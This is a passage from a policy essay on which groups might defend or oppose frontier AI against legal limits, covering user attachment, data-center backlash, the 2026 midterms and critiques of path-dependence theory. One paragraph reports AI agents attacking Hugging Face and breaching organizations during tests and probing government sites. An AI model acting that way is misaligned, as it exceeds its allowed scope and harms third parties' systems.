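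*Policy Makes Mass Politics* (Campbell 2012), a review of this research, finds that a protective constituency is more likely to form when a benefit is large, long-lasting, visible and traceable to government, and when its recipients are easy to find and organize. How officials treat recipients also matters.

Many programs do not meet these conditions. The Family and Medical Leave Act gives American workers 12 weeks of unpaid leave to care for a relative, but few can afford to use it, and no group has formed to defend or expand it. A 1988 law capped what Medicare patients paid for serious illness and charged retirees for the new protection. Few expected to need the protection and many already had private insurance, so older people lobbied Congress, which repealed the law.

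People also overlook benefits they receive indirectly. Good Authority's *The invisible American welfare state* (2011) reproduces Mettler's figures, in which 60 percent of people who took the mortgage interest tax deduction said they had never used a government social program, compared with 25 percent of food stamp recipients. Mettler argues in *Why Americans Can't See Government* that organized interests notice hidden benefits and lobby for them while most citizens stay silent.

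Yet 44 percent of Social Security recipients also said they had never used a government social program, and recipients defend Social Security vigorously. People can evidently defend a benefit without thinking of it as a government social program, as long as they notice when someone threatens it.

Users get ChatGPT from a company, and government has merely not banned it, so they are unlikely to thank Congress for it. Whether they would defend the industry probably depends more on whether they would notice a loss and trace it to a new legal limit.

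### A billion users

More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week. In July 2025, when it had about 700 million weekly users, they sent roughly 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each, and most were unrelated to work. Most users live outside the United States and can't vote there. Few pay for ChatGPT; in February 2026 OpenAI reported 50 million subscribers among 900 million weekly users, or under 6 percent.

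The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money would persuade them to give up generative AI for a month, and the average among users was $98. That is a lot for something most people get free, but far less than the average retiree's Social Security payment of about $2,000 a month. The average doesn't show how much AI is worth to people who depend on it for their income. It is also the value of all generative AI, and a user who lost only ChatGPT could switch to a rival.

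Users could protect the industry even without organizing. Politicians hesitate to regulate a service that millions of people rely on every day, because they expect an angry reaction. Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, call this "platform power". The protection weakens when an issue leads people to think as citizens rather than consumers, as when Facebook's handling of personal data became a political scandal.

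In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed capping the growth of Uber's fleet. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed riders the long waits it predicted under the cap, and the city shelved the plan. Three years later, after congestion had worsened and several drivers had killed themselves, the city council passed a cap. Uber had far more riders by then, but its larger user base did not prevent the cap.

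### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the protest's first days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many users objected to losing the choice of model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

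OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It retired the model again in February 2026. By then, only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) reported 21,900 signatures that month, but this time OpenAI did not bring the model back.

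The protesters were few but persistent. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts over eight months, or almost ten per account. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or an ongoing relationship and 28 percent said nothing else could replace it. (An AI model sorted the posts, so these shares are approximate.)

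These intense protests show that some people will fight to keep an AI model, but the protesters were fighting its developer. The *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) announced a campaign against OpenAI, which it accused of a "calculated breach of trust". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that other users were building their own versions of the model.

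These users were also defending an old model, GPT-4o, against a newer one. A cap on training would not have taken GPT-4o away, and it might have given OpenAI less reason to retire the model by slowing the arrival of successors. A law ordering companies to withdraw existing models, however, would have threatened what these users valued.

### TikTok's calls to Congress

In March 2024 TikTok, which claimed 170 million American users, urged them to call Congress about a bill that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Their calls jammed congressional phone lines, but a House committee approved the bill 50–0 the same day, and the full House passed it 352–65 six days later.

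The benefit was visible, people used it daily, and the app told them whom to blame. The campaign failed anyway, partly because it seemed to confirm the sponsors' warning that a foreign-owned app could manipulate American politics. An American AI company would not face that suspicion, but legislators worried about AI's influence over its users might react similarly if a chatbot asked a hundred million people to call them.

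TikTok's users may have mattered more after the bill became law. The app was unavailable for about half a day in January 2025, and Donald Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcement. He had said he was fond of TikTok because he believed it had helped him with young voters. One of his party's largest donors also had a big stake in TikTok's owner, so users were not the only possible reason for the delays. In January 2026 a mostly American venture took over the app in the United States, which gave the government the change of ownership it wanted and let users keep the service. This suggests that a limit is easier to enforce if people can keep using the product.

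Italy's privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked in the country for about four weeks in 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, as more people used tools to get around the block. Users who can evade a ban have less reason to campaign against it. But ChatGPT was only four months old then, and a ban today would disrupt far more people's work.

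### Workers who build data centers and workers who run them

Data centers employ few people once they open. In 2024, legislative auditors in Virginia, the state with the most data centers, estimated that a typical one employs about 50 people, roughly half of them contractors, while about 1,500 may work on the site at the height of construction. Nationally, the Census Bureau counted 501,000 data center workers in 2023, or about 0.3 percent of American employment. Many of them worked on services unrelated to AI.

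Construction workers have a stake in the industry's continued growth. Suppose a region starts a new data center every six months, each takes 18 months to build, and each employs an average of 1,000 people during construction. Three projects will be under way at any time, supporting 3,000 construction jobs. If each data center employs an average of 50 people once it opens, the first 20 will provide 1,000 permanent jobs. If building then stops, those permanent jobs will remain, but all 3,000 construction jobs will disappear.

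Construction unions also meet Campbell's condition about organization better than AI users do. They already have members, money and relationships with local politicians, and they have supported data center projects in many places. But their members are paid for construction work regardless of what a data center is used for. A cap on training would hurt them only if it reduced construction, and data centers that serve existing models also need electricians. A limit on all new computing power would threaten them much more directly.

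Other unions have members whose jobs AI might replace. The AFL-CIO, a federation that includes the construction unions, opposed a 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Organized labor is therefore unlikely to defend AI in general, though construction unions could strongly defend particular projects.

AI developers have few employees, but those employees have unusual leverage over their companies and often own shares in them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned, and he returned within days. The employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because they were expecting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. But financial interest doesn't determine their politics, since over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026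 letter in favor of being able to slow down.

### Shareholders and falling markets

Shareholders have a claim on income from future models, so a training cap could cost them money even if users noticed no change. Such losses could reach many families. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, 58 percent of American families owned stock, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, with a median holding of $52,000. By late 2025, seven technology companies, all investing in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

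If a family held the median amount in a fund that tracks this index, it would have about $17,000 in those seven companies. A cap that cut their value by 20 percent would cost the family about $3,500, or 7 percent of its holding in the fund. Markets often move that much in a few months for other reasons. Many people also don't know which companies their funds own, so for them the stake in AI resembles one of Mettler's hidden benefits.

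Stock ownership also differs from Social Security, which poorer retirees depend on most. The richest tenth of American households own close to 90 percent of stocks, and most of these households could absorb a loss. Many public employees have pensions that pay a fixed amount regardless of the market, so their pension fund and the government behind it would bear the loss. Retirees who live on their own savings are more likely to become politically active, because they could lose income and already have an effective lobby.

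A general collapse in AI stocks would be much harder to overlook. The economist Gita Gopinath estimated in October 2025 that a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would destroy about $20 trillion of American household wealth. Whether politicians then protected the industry would probably depend on whom voters blamed.

When the House rejected a bank rescue in September 2008, the S&P 500 fell almost 9 percent in a day, and the House passed a revised version that week. In April 2025 Trump paused most of his new tariffs after they caused stocks and bonds to fall sharply. Both times, investors could trace the loss to a political decision that officials could reverse. By contrast, after the dot-com crash and a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed stricter rules for companies in 2002.

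If share prices began to fall on the day Congress passed a training cap, Congress would therefore come under heavy pressure to back down. A fall caused by companies' overspending would be more likely to weaken the industry. In November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout in response to talk of a federal guarantee for AI investment, though officials find that easier to do before a crash than after one.

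### Which group could become a strong constituency

The ratings below are judgments about the United States, since nobody has measured these groups' willingness to act on a specific limit.

| Group | Stake in existing AI | Stake in the next model | Ability to organize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional users | Small | Very small | Weak |
| People whose work or daily life depends on AI | Large | Small, unless competitors get better models | Weak, but could grow through professional groups |
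| Construction unions | Small | Moderate, if a cap reduces building | Strong |
| Employees of AI developers | Large | Large | Strong inside companies, but divided |
| Shareholders | Moderate | Moderate to large | Strong for big funds, weak for most households |

People who depend on AI could become the strongest constituency against a rollback. They most resemble Campbell's poorer retirees, because they would lose a lot quickly and know why. A freelancer who uses AI to handle twice as many clients might write to Congress about a ban, while someone who occasionally asks for a recipe would not. Researchers could check this by repeating Campbell's test to see whether, among people with similar incomes and jobs, those who rely most on AI are the most likely to contact officials about it. The best evidence would be letters written without a company's prompting.

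Shareholders are more likely than users to become a mass constituency against a cap on training. If the cap left existing models in use, users who opposed it would have to believe they were losing something they had never tried. Shareholders' stake will become more visible if Anthropic completes its planned stock market listing, because Anthropic's value depends more directly on future models than Microsoft's or Alphabet's does. An early sign of resistance would be pension funds or retirees' groups lobbying against such a cap.

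## Backlash against data centers, costs and accidents

AI's growth also creates opponents among people who bear its costs without having chosen to. The political scientists Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, argue that self-undermining feedback is probably very common, although most research had concentrated on policies that strengthen their own support. They went on to describe three ways in which it can work:

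- Unexpected losses. A policy turns out to hurt groups that can already organize, and they turn against it.
- Voters' aversion to losses. People mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, so politicians can win votes by attacking what a policy costs.
- A growing menu of alternatives. Once someone develops a workable replacement, people who tolerated the policy for lack of anything better have a reason to abandon it.

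Private investors pay for most of frontier AI, but governments have helped with tax exemptions and permits, so voters can blame officials for the costs. If a data center lowers a household's property tax by $150 a year and raises its electricity bill by $100, the household is $50 better off. But if it feels losses twice as strongly as gains, it will feel $50 worse off. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes polling from earlier in the year that fits this pattern. More people expected a data center to help local tax revenue than to hurt it, but the public was still skeptical of having one nearby. But people may simply have judged that the costs were larger than the benefits.

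### How new demand reaches household bills

By November 2026, U.S. electricity prices had risen more than 6 percent in a year and 39 percent in five years, faster than overall inflation, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026).

Data centers can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. They may need new power lines and substations, and utilities often spread that cost over all their customers. They can also raise the price of power itself. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available when demand peaks. Every plant PJM accepts gets the same price, set by the most expensive one it needs.

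Data centers can pay their own electricity bills in full and still raise other people's. Suppose existing customers on a grid buy 100 units at $10 each, for $1,000 in all. New data centers add 5 units of demand, which only costlier plants can meet, and the price rises to $15 a unit for everyone. The data centers pay $75 for what they use, but the existing customers' total bill rises from $1,000 to $1,500.

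PJM's auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the second auction's $14.7 billion cost to existing and expected data centers.

However, a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because the grid's fixed costs were spread over more sales. If the wires cost $1,000 a year and customers use 100 units of electricity, they pay $10 per unit for the wires. If new customers raise usage to 110 units, that falls to about $9.09, so existing customers gain as long as the new ones require less than $100 a year in upgrades.

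Both findings can be right, because new demand can lower bills while a grid has spare capacity and raise them once capacity runs short, and the Berkeley study covers years before PJM's price jump. The study also attributes much of the national increase to other causes, including aging equipment, wildfires and natural gas prices, so the 39 percent rise does not measure what data centers cost households. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that data centers were then paying their share of costs, but warned that continued growth could add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly bill by 2040.

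Most voters never see this accounting, only a higher bill and a large building that uses a lot of electricity. In Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida, said that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time he knocked on a door.

### Why neighbors can organize

Opponents of a local data center avoid much of Olson's collective action problem because they are few, they often know one another, and a town council can give them what they want. In Trenton, Ohio, a petition to ban large data centers had 336 valid signatures, about 4 percent of the city's registered voters. When the council declined to put the ban on the ballot, the state's supreme court ordered it to do so, as Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* reports. The ban passed with 80 percent of the vote.

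On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side that favored restrictions won 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 27 restrictive or critical measures that passed and 13 favorable ones that failed, though other trackers give slightly different totals. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large industrial projects. About half of the measures were in Ohio. The table lists examples, with unofficial Ohio results from WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

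| Place | What voters chose | Share in favor of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Perry, Ohio | Developers seeking tax incentives must post a bond to back their promises on jobs and revenue | 87% |
| Granville, Ohio | A ban on all data centers | 82% |
| Ashville, Ohio | Rejection of an agreement with the developer EdgeConneX | 82% |
| Joliet, Illinois | An advisory vote for restrictions | Nearly 80% |
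| Wilmington, Ohio | Reversal of four rezonings next to a proposed site | At least 79% |
| Defiance, Ohio | A ban on data centers larger than 25 megawatts | 65% |
| Grove City, Ohio | A citywide vote on any project above set limits on land, power or water | 54.6% |

Three towns in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums on data centers. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that a Kansas measure went further, with a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can reverse the ban, a requirement evidently meant to protect it from later officials.

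Ohio voters also punished politicians. At least 70 percent of voters in Piqua voted to recall each of three city commissioners, and 73 percent in Urbana voted to recall the mayor. These recalls are a clearer warning to local officials elsewhere than Alex Bores's defeat is to members of Congress, because voters removed the Ohio officials over this issue.

These votes will probably slow construction less than their margins suggest. More than 200 data centers are planned or under construction in Ohio, and most of those with permits will go ahead because state laws often protect approved projects from later rules. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), written for developers and investors, notes that existing facilities may earn higher rents because new local limits reduce competition. The owner of a finished data center could therefore gain from a ban on new ones, just as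 established firms gain from barriers to newcomers in Stigler's account.

By early 2025, local opponents had blocked $18 billion of data center projects and delayed another $46 billion, according to Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such opposition.

State governments can do more than towns. About a quarter of the data center capacity due to open in the United States by 2030 is in Texas. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, announced in 2026 that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centers. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that Texas shut down its automatic permit system after the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said he had paused permits "in name only", promised a moratorium on construction and won. Oregon has paused some permits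 too. *Data center ban won't be on fall ballot* (Henry, 2026) reports that organizers in Ohio missed the deadline to put a statewide ban on the 2026 ballot and hope to put one on the ballot in 2027.

### Jobs and accidents

Job losses are harder to campaign on than electricity bills. A laid-off worker may not know whether AI was the reason, and there is no local permit to oppose. Data centers may attract some of the anger over job losses because they are visible. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent "a fear and an angst that voters have about being replaced by ...". He wants stronger AI safeguards, so he has a reason to interpret the backlash that way.

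Congress has so far seen more proposals to help displaced workers than to prevent displacement. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's proposal for a retraining fund that would draw on revenue from data centers. The fund would make the industry pay for some of the harm without restricting any model.

Accidents involve frontier models more directly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations in misconfigured tests. In September, OpenAI said its agents had probed American government websites. NDTV Profit lists a series of AI-enabled hacks among the reasons public concern grew that year.

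The victims did not form a lobby against frontier AI, but legislators acted. Hugging Face met the conditions for the first of Jacobs and Weaver's mechanisms, since it had suffered an unexpected loss and could organize, but its chief executive responded by calling for more open AI. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy proposed making developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond.

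### What the November elections show

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. By December 3 they had 260 of the 435 House seats, with two Louisiana runoffs still to come, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. They previously held 47 Senate seats. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30.

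The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) cites high prices, the war with Iran and concern about corruption among the reasons voters turned against Republicans. But PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that several winning Democrats, including the new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, campaigned hard against data centers.

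In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and environmental groups attacked Husted for supporting tax breaks for their developers. This is an example of Jacobs and Weaver's second mechanism, since Brown gave voters a person to blame for a cost they had noticed. Well before the election, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned that data centers were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

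In an NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, which adds up to the widely reported 56 percent. The poll shows that many voters had the subject in mind, but it doesn't measure how many votes the subject changed. People could rate several issues as major, and most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a data center in their area but still voted for Republican candidates.

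The NBC question also combined AI with data centers. A voter worried about power bills and a voter worried about losing control of AI could give the same answer, but only the second would have a clear reason to support a cap on training.

Far fewer people pick AI when polls make them choose between issues. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), only 4 percent named AI as their first or second most important issue, while 46 percent named the cost of living. The two polls used different questions, so they can't show how much concern about AI grew between June and November. The issues may also overlap, since someone angry about electricity prices might well have chosen the cost of living.

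Even a few changed votes could have mattered. If one in twenty of NBC's 56 percent had switched from a Republican to a Democrat over AI or data centers, that 2.8 percent of voters would have shifted the margin by 5.6 points. Precinct results could help test this. If data centers changed votes, Democrats should have gained more near proposed sites than in otherwise similar places.

The new majority can investigate the industry and decide which bills reach a vote, but it can't pass most laws alone. Democrats will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 30 Republican representatives if every member voted and no Democrat defected. Before the election, Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reports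 that he later sounded more open on healthcare.

### From local anger to limits on frontier models

There is some evidence that opposition to data centers is part of a wider distrust of AI. In the CBS exit poll, people who thought AI does more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centers and also called for a pause in AI development.

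People may dislike data centers because they already distrust AI, or they may come to distrust AI because they dislike the data centers. Cheaper electricity would do little to change the first group's views but might win over many in the second. Lawrence combined both causes and won, but his win is little evidence of how many of his voters wanted a pause.

Most of the November measures did not affect frontier AI. The common 25-megawatt cap comes closest, because it blocks the large campuses that frontier developers want. But if each AI chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a 25-megawatt site could power nearly 17,000 chips, more than the low end of Barnett's range for the number needed to train a frontier model. Developers can also build elsewhere. Analysts quoted in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*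 expected tighter regulation rather than broad bans and thought projects might move to other states.

The local measures did give officials more alternatives. Officials who once could only approve or reject a project can now copy a size limit, a bond for tax incentives or a citywide vote from another town. This may weaken support for unrestricted building, as Jacobs and Weaver's third mechanism predicts. But it may also weaken the case for limits on frontier models by giving politicians easier ways to satisfy angry voters. They could make data centers pay higher electricity rates, fund retraining for workers and hold developers liable for accidents without capping the training of any model.

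How far this would work depends on why people object. In the NBC poll, 76 percent opposed a new data center in their community. Opponents would remain a majority unless removing the cost to households changed the minds of at least 34 percent of them (26 of every 76). Ohio residents also complained of noise, pollution, water use and secrecy, which a new electricity rate would not fix.

### Paying for power

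AI companies have tried to address complaints about electricity bills. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers and to stop asking towns for property tax cuts. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that signed a White House pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centers need.

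Eight months later voters restricted data centers almost everywhere they had the chance, so the pledges evidently had not satisfied them. But this is a weak test of cost-shifting, because bills had not fallen and voters had little reason to trust an unenforceable promise. Building new power plants would also protect other customers more than paying the market price would, because it would prevent the shortage that raises that price for everyone.

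After the election, Congress took up a stronger version, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which two senators from each party had introduced in September. The bill directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. It also speeds up permits for power plants, transmission lines and data centers. Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026) reports that the bill sets a two-year timeline for major environmental reviews and gives opponents 150 days to file many kinds of lawsuits.

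The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 on November 19, and the House passed it by 249 to 176 on December 1, sending it to Trump, who had said he supported it. Many big technology companies supported the bill, according to KIOS's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026), but Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) reported that the major AI companies had avoided public statements about it. Their open support might have lost the bill votes after such an election.

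The BAAJA bill's benefit to households looks modest. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who co-wrote the bill, that data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, $35 billion more than under current policy. If the whole $35 billion went toward lowering bills for America's roughly 130 million households, each would save about $27 a year. The household whose monthly bill rose from $100 to $139 is paying $468 more a year. Building power plants faster could save it more, but that would take years, and data centers might use much of the new supply.

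Democrats split over the permitting bill. In the House, 46 voted for it and 165 against. In the Senate, 15 members of the party's caucus, including its leader, Chuck Schumer, helped pass it. Senator Ed Markey called it a "greased-up slip n' slide" for data centers. Oregon's two Democratic senators held up the final vote while they pushed for amendments, including one to ban data centers on public land, according to HeadTopics' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026).

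The outcome suggests that Congress finds it easier to shift the costs of data centers than to restrict the centers themselves. It is weaker evidence about the next Congress, because Republicans controlled both chambers when the bill passed and Democrats will control them from January. Many Democrats also wanted the bill for the sake of wind and solar power, whatever they thought of AI.

Christy Goldfuss of the Natural Resources Defense Council, which opposed the bill, estimates that the cost-shifting provisions that respond to voters' anger and the measures to speed up transmission lines make up only about a quarter of it. Another part, called "project certainty", makes it harder for courts and future administrations to change projects after approval. Jacobs and Weaver had doubted that self-undermining feedback always leads to change, and this bill shows why. Anger over data centers helped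 produce a law that could protect many of the projects voters dislike, including power plants built to serve AI, from changes by future elected officials.

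## Objections to path-dependence theory and cases where industries were limited

Public anger sometimes leads to laws that limit an industry. Governments have phased out a class of profitable chemicals, ended established airlines' protection from competition and helped cut American smoking by more than two-thirds. These defeats need explaining if path dependence is as strong as its theorists suggest. Several economists and political scientists think the theory exaggerates how hard it is to leave an established course.

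### Do markets correct their own mistakes?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that most path dependence does no harm that anyone could have prevented. They point out that a person who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it. A buyer may choose a product that turns out worse than its rival, although nobody could have known at the time. An error is correctable only if a better option was known and feasible and people still failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis expect such errors to be rare in markets, because whoever spots one can profit by fixing it.

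Liebowitz and Margolis adapt an example from Arthur in which firms choose between two sites. The first firm would earn 10 at site A and only 4 at site B, but B becomes the better site once enough firms have settled there. They calculate that if the landowners expect 100 firms, A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting the early ones and B's owner up to 2,090, so B's owner can outbid A's. They also cite video recorders. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS arrived in 1977 with four hours of recording time to Betamax's two and was outselling it within months.

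The best-known dispute concerns the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1873. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with it because they had no way to coordinate a switch. He also repeated a claim that learning the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. The Library of Congress (2023) recounts that a Navy test of Dvorak reported a production gain of about 74 percent. But August Dvorak, who designed the layout, was then a commander in the Navy and its efficiency expert. In 1956 the federal government ran its own test and kept QWERTY. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior.

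Ergonomic studies have put Dvorak 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent ahead of QWERTY. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, replies that even a small advantage should normally win in a competitive market unless something blocks it. Suppose a typist who types four hours a day would become 5 percent faster with Dvorak, saving about 11 minutes a day. If retraining took 100 hours, she would need about two working years to recover that time, so she is right to stay with QWERTY. A beginner has nothing to unlearn, but in the typewriter era a shortage of Dvorak machines could have held her back. Most computers now let users switch layouts in their settings, but hardly anyone does, which suggests that the advantage is small. QWERTY is a better example of a design that outlived its purpose than of a costly mistake, since Kay finds that it was close to the best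 available solution to jamming in early typewriters.

Pierson replies that politics lacks the market's means of correction. An investor can patent a better machine or buy land where a new industry would thrive, but nobody can buy a share in a better AI law and collect the gains later. Badly designed agencies also seldom face a rival ready to take over their work, as badly run firms do. He also argues that mistakes need not be correctable to matter, because even an unavoidable one can explain how a country got where it is. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) partly concede the point in *Path Dependence*. They find no empirical support for claims that private markets lock in inferior outcomes, but add that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

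Pierson's answer is strong for institutions, but he allows that competition may help to explain elections and relations between states. Both affect limits on frontier AI. A party can win votes by offering a limit that the governing party refuses. Competition between states mostly discourages limits, because countries that fall behind lose out. It would therefore loosen a limit that was too strict faster than it would produce one that was missing.

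### Increasing returns without path dependence

In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) criticizes the theory's logic more than its examples. He shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to determine the outcome of a process.

Increasing returns do not always make early events decisive. In one example, an urn starts with one maroon ball and two brown balls, and each ball drawn is put back. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each color, while drawing brown on draw number *t* adds 2<sup>*t*</sup> brown balls. A maroon ball on the first draw raises maroon's share from 33 to 40 percent, and a brown one raises brown's share from 67 to 80 percent. Both colors have increasing returns, but brown's are so much stronger that the urn ends up almost entirely brown whatever happens early on. Page thinks gasoline cars won for the same reason. Electric cars sold better at first,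 but gasoline was much easier to get to a mostly rural population, so he expects it would have won almost every time if history were rerun.

Path dependence can also arise without increasing returns, when one choice uses up what the alternatives need. Easy oil profits, for example, can destroy the incentive to develop other industries. In AI, scaling could crowd out a different technical approach by taking the electricity, chips and engineers that approach would need.

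Pierson defines path dependence as a process with increasing returns, so the dispute over whether increasing returns are necessary is partly about words. Page's other point, that they are not sufficient, is more damaging. Evidence that AI has fixed costs and learning effects does not show that an early intervention would have changed how the industry developed. But even the only likely outcome can become harder to reverse over time. Even if gasoline cars were always going to win, replacing them became harder once suburbs and filling stations had spread. Page's objection therefore weakens claims about what governments could have achieved in 2020 more than claims about how hard it would be to limit AI in 2030.

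### Hidden conflict and rival explanations

Peters, Pierre and King (2005), in *The Politics of Path Dependency*, object that the theory hides political conflict and explains change poorly. A policy that survives for 30 years may look settled even if opponents attacked it every year and narrowly lost. A historian who knows the outcome can easily leave the losers out, and then can't explain it if they eventually win. *A critique of the use of path dependency in policy studies* (2005) considers the related charge that the concept explains only stability. It concludes that the concept is still useful if scholars also look for other ways policies develop over time.

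Research on self-undermining feedback and on gradual change answers much of this objection, but it can make the theory harder to test. If researchers count a policy's survival as self-reinforcing feedback and its repeal as self-undermining feedback, no outcome could contradict the theory. They have to say in advance which they expect, and under what conditions.

Vergne and Durand (2010), in *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence*, find it unclear how scholars can support claims of path dependence with evidence. A historical case contains one sequence of events, which someone else can usually attribute to efficiency, power or luck. Vergne and Durand recommend simulations, experiments and counterfactual studies over historical cases. In *Chance and necessity revisited*, Vergne adds that the theory assumes early events could have gone otherwise, which is hard to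 connect to observations.

Nobody can run an experiment on national AI policies, and simulating an urn model shows only what would happen if politics worked like the model. Historical comparisons can still help if the rival explanations predict different results, as they did in Campbell's study of retirees. Industries that lost are also useful cases, because testing the theory only on industries that survived could not show it to be wrong.

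### CFC producers and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation. Producers disputed the science for more than a decade. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

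In September 1986 the main American industry lobby endorsed international limits on the growth of CFC production. American firms feared that Congress would otherwise restrict only them. A treaty would also bind their European competitors, who resisted limits longer. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs but earned only about 2 percent of its revenue from them, and it was well placed to sell substitutes.

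In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which was to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but they did not firmly tie it to CFCs until after the signing. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Later amendments required rich countries to end almost all CFC production by 1996.

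Substitutes made the CFC phaseout much easier, but most were not ready when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. DuPont had stopped most of its research on them around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them without a limit on CFCs. Governments that wait for an industry to produce an alternative before setting a limit may therefore wait a long time, because the industry may not develop one until the limit is set.

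### Airline deregulation

The rules that airline deregulation removed had protected the established airlines. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies seeking to enter the business and granted none.

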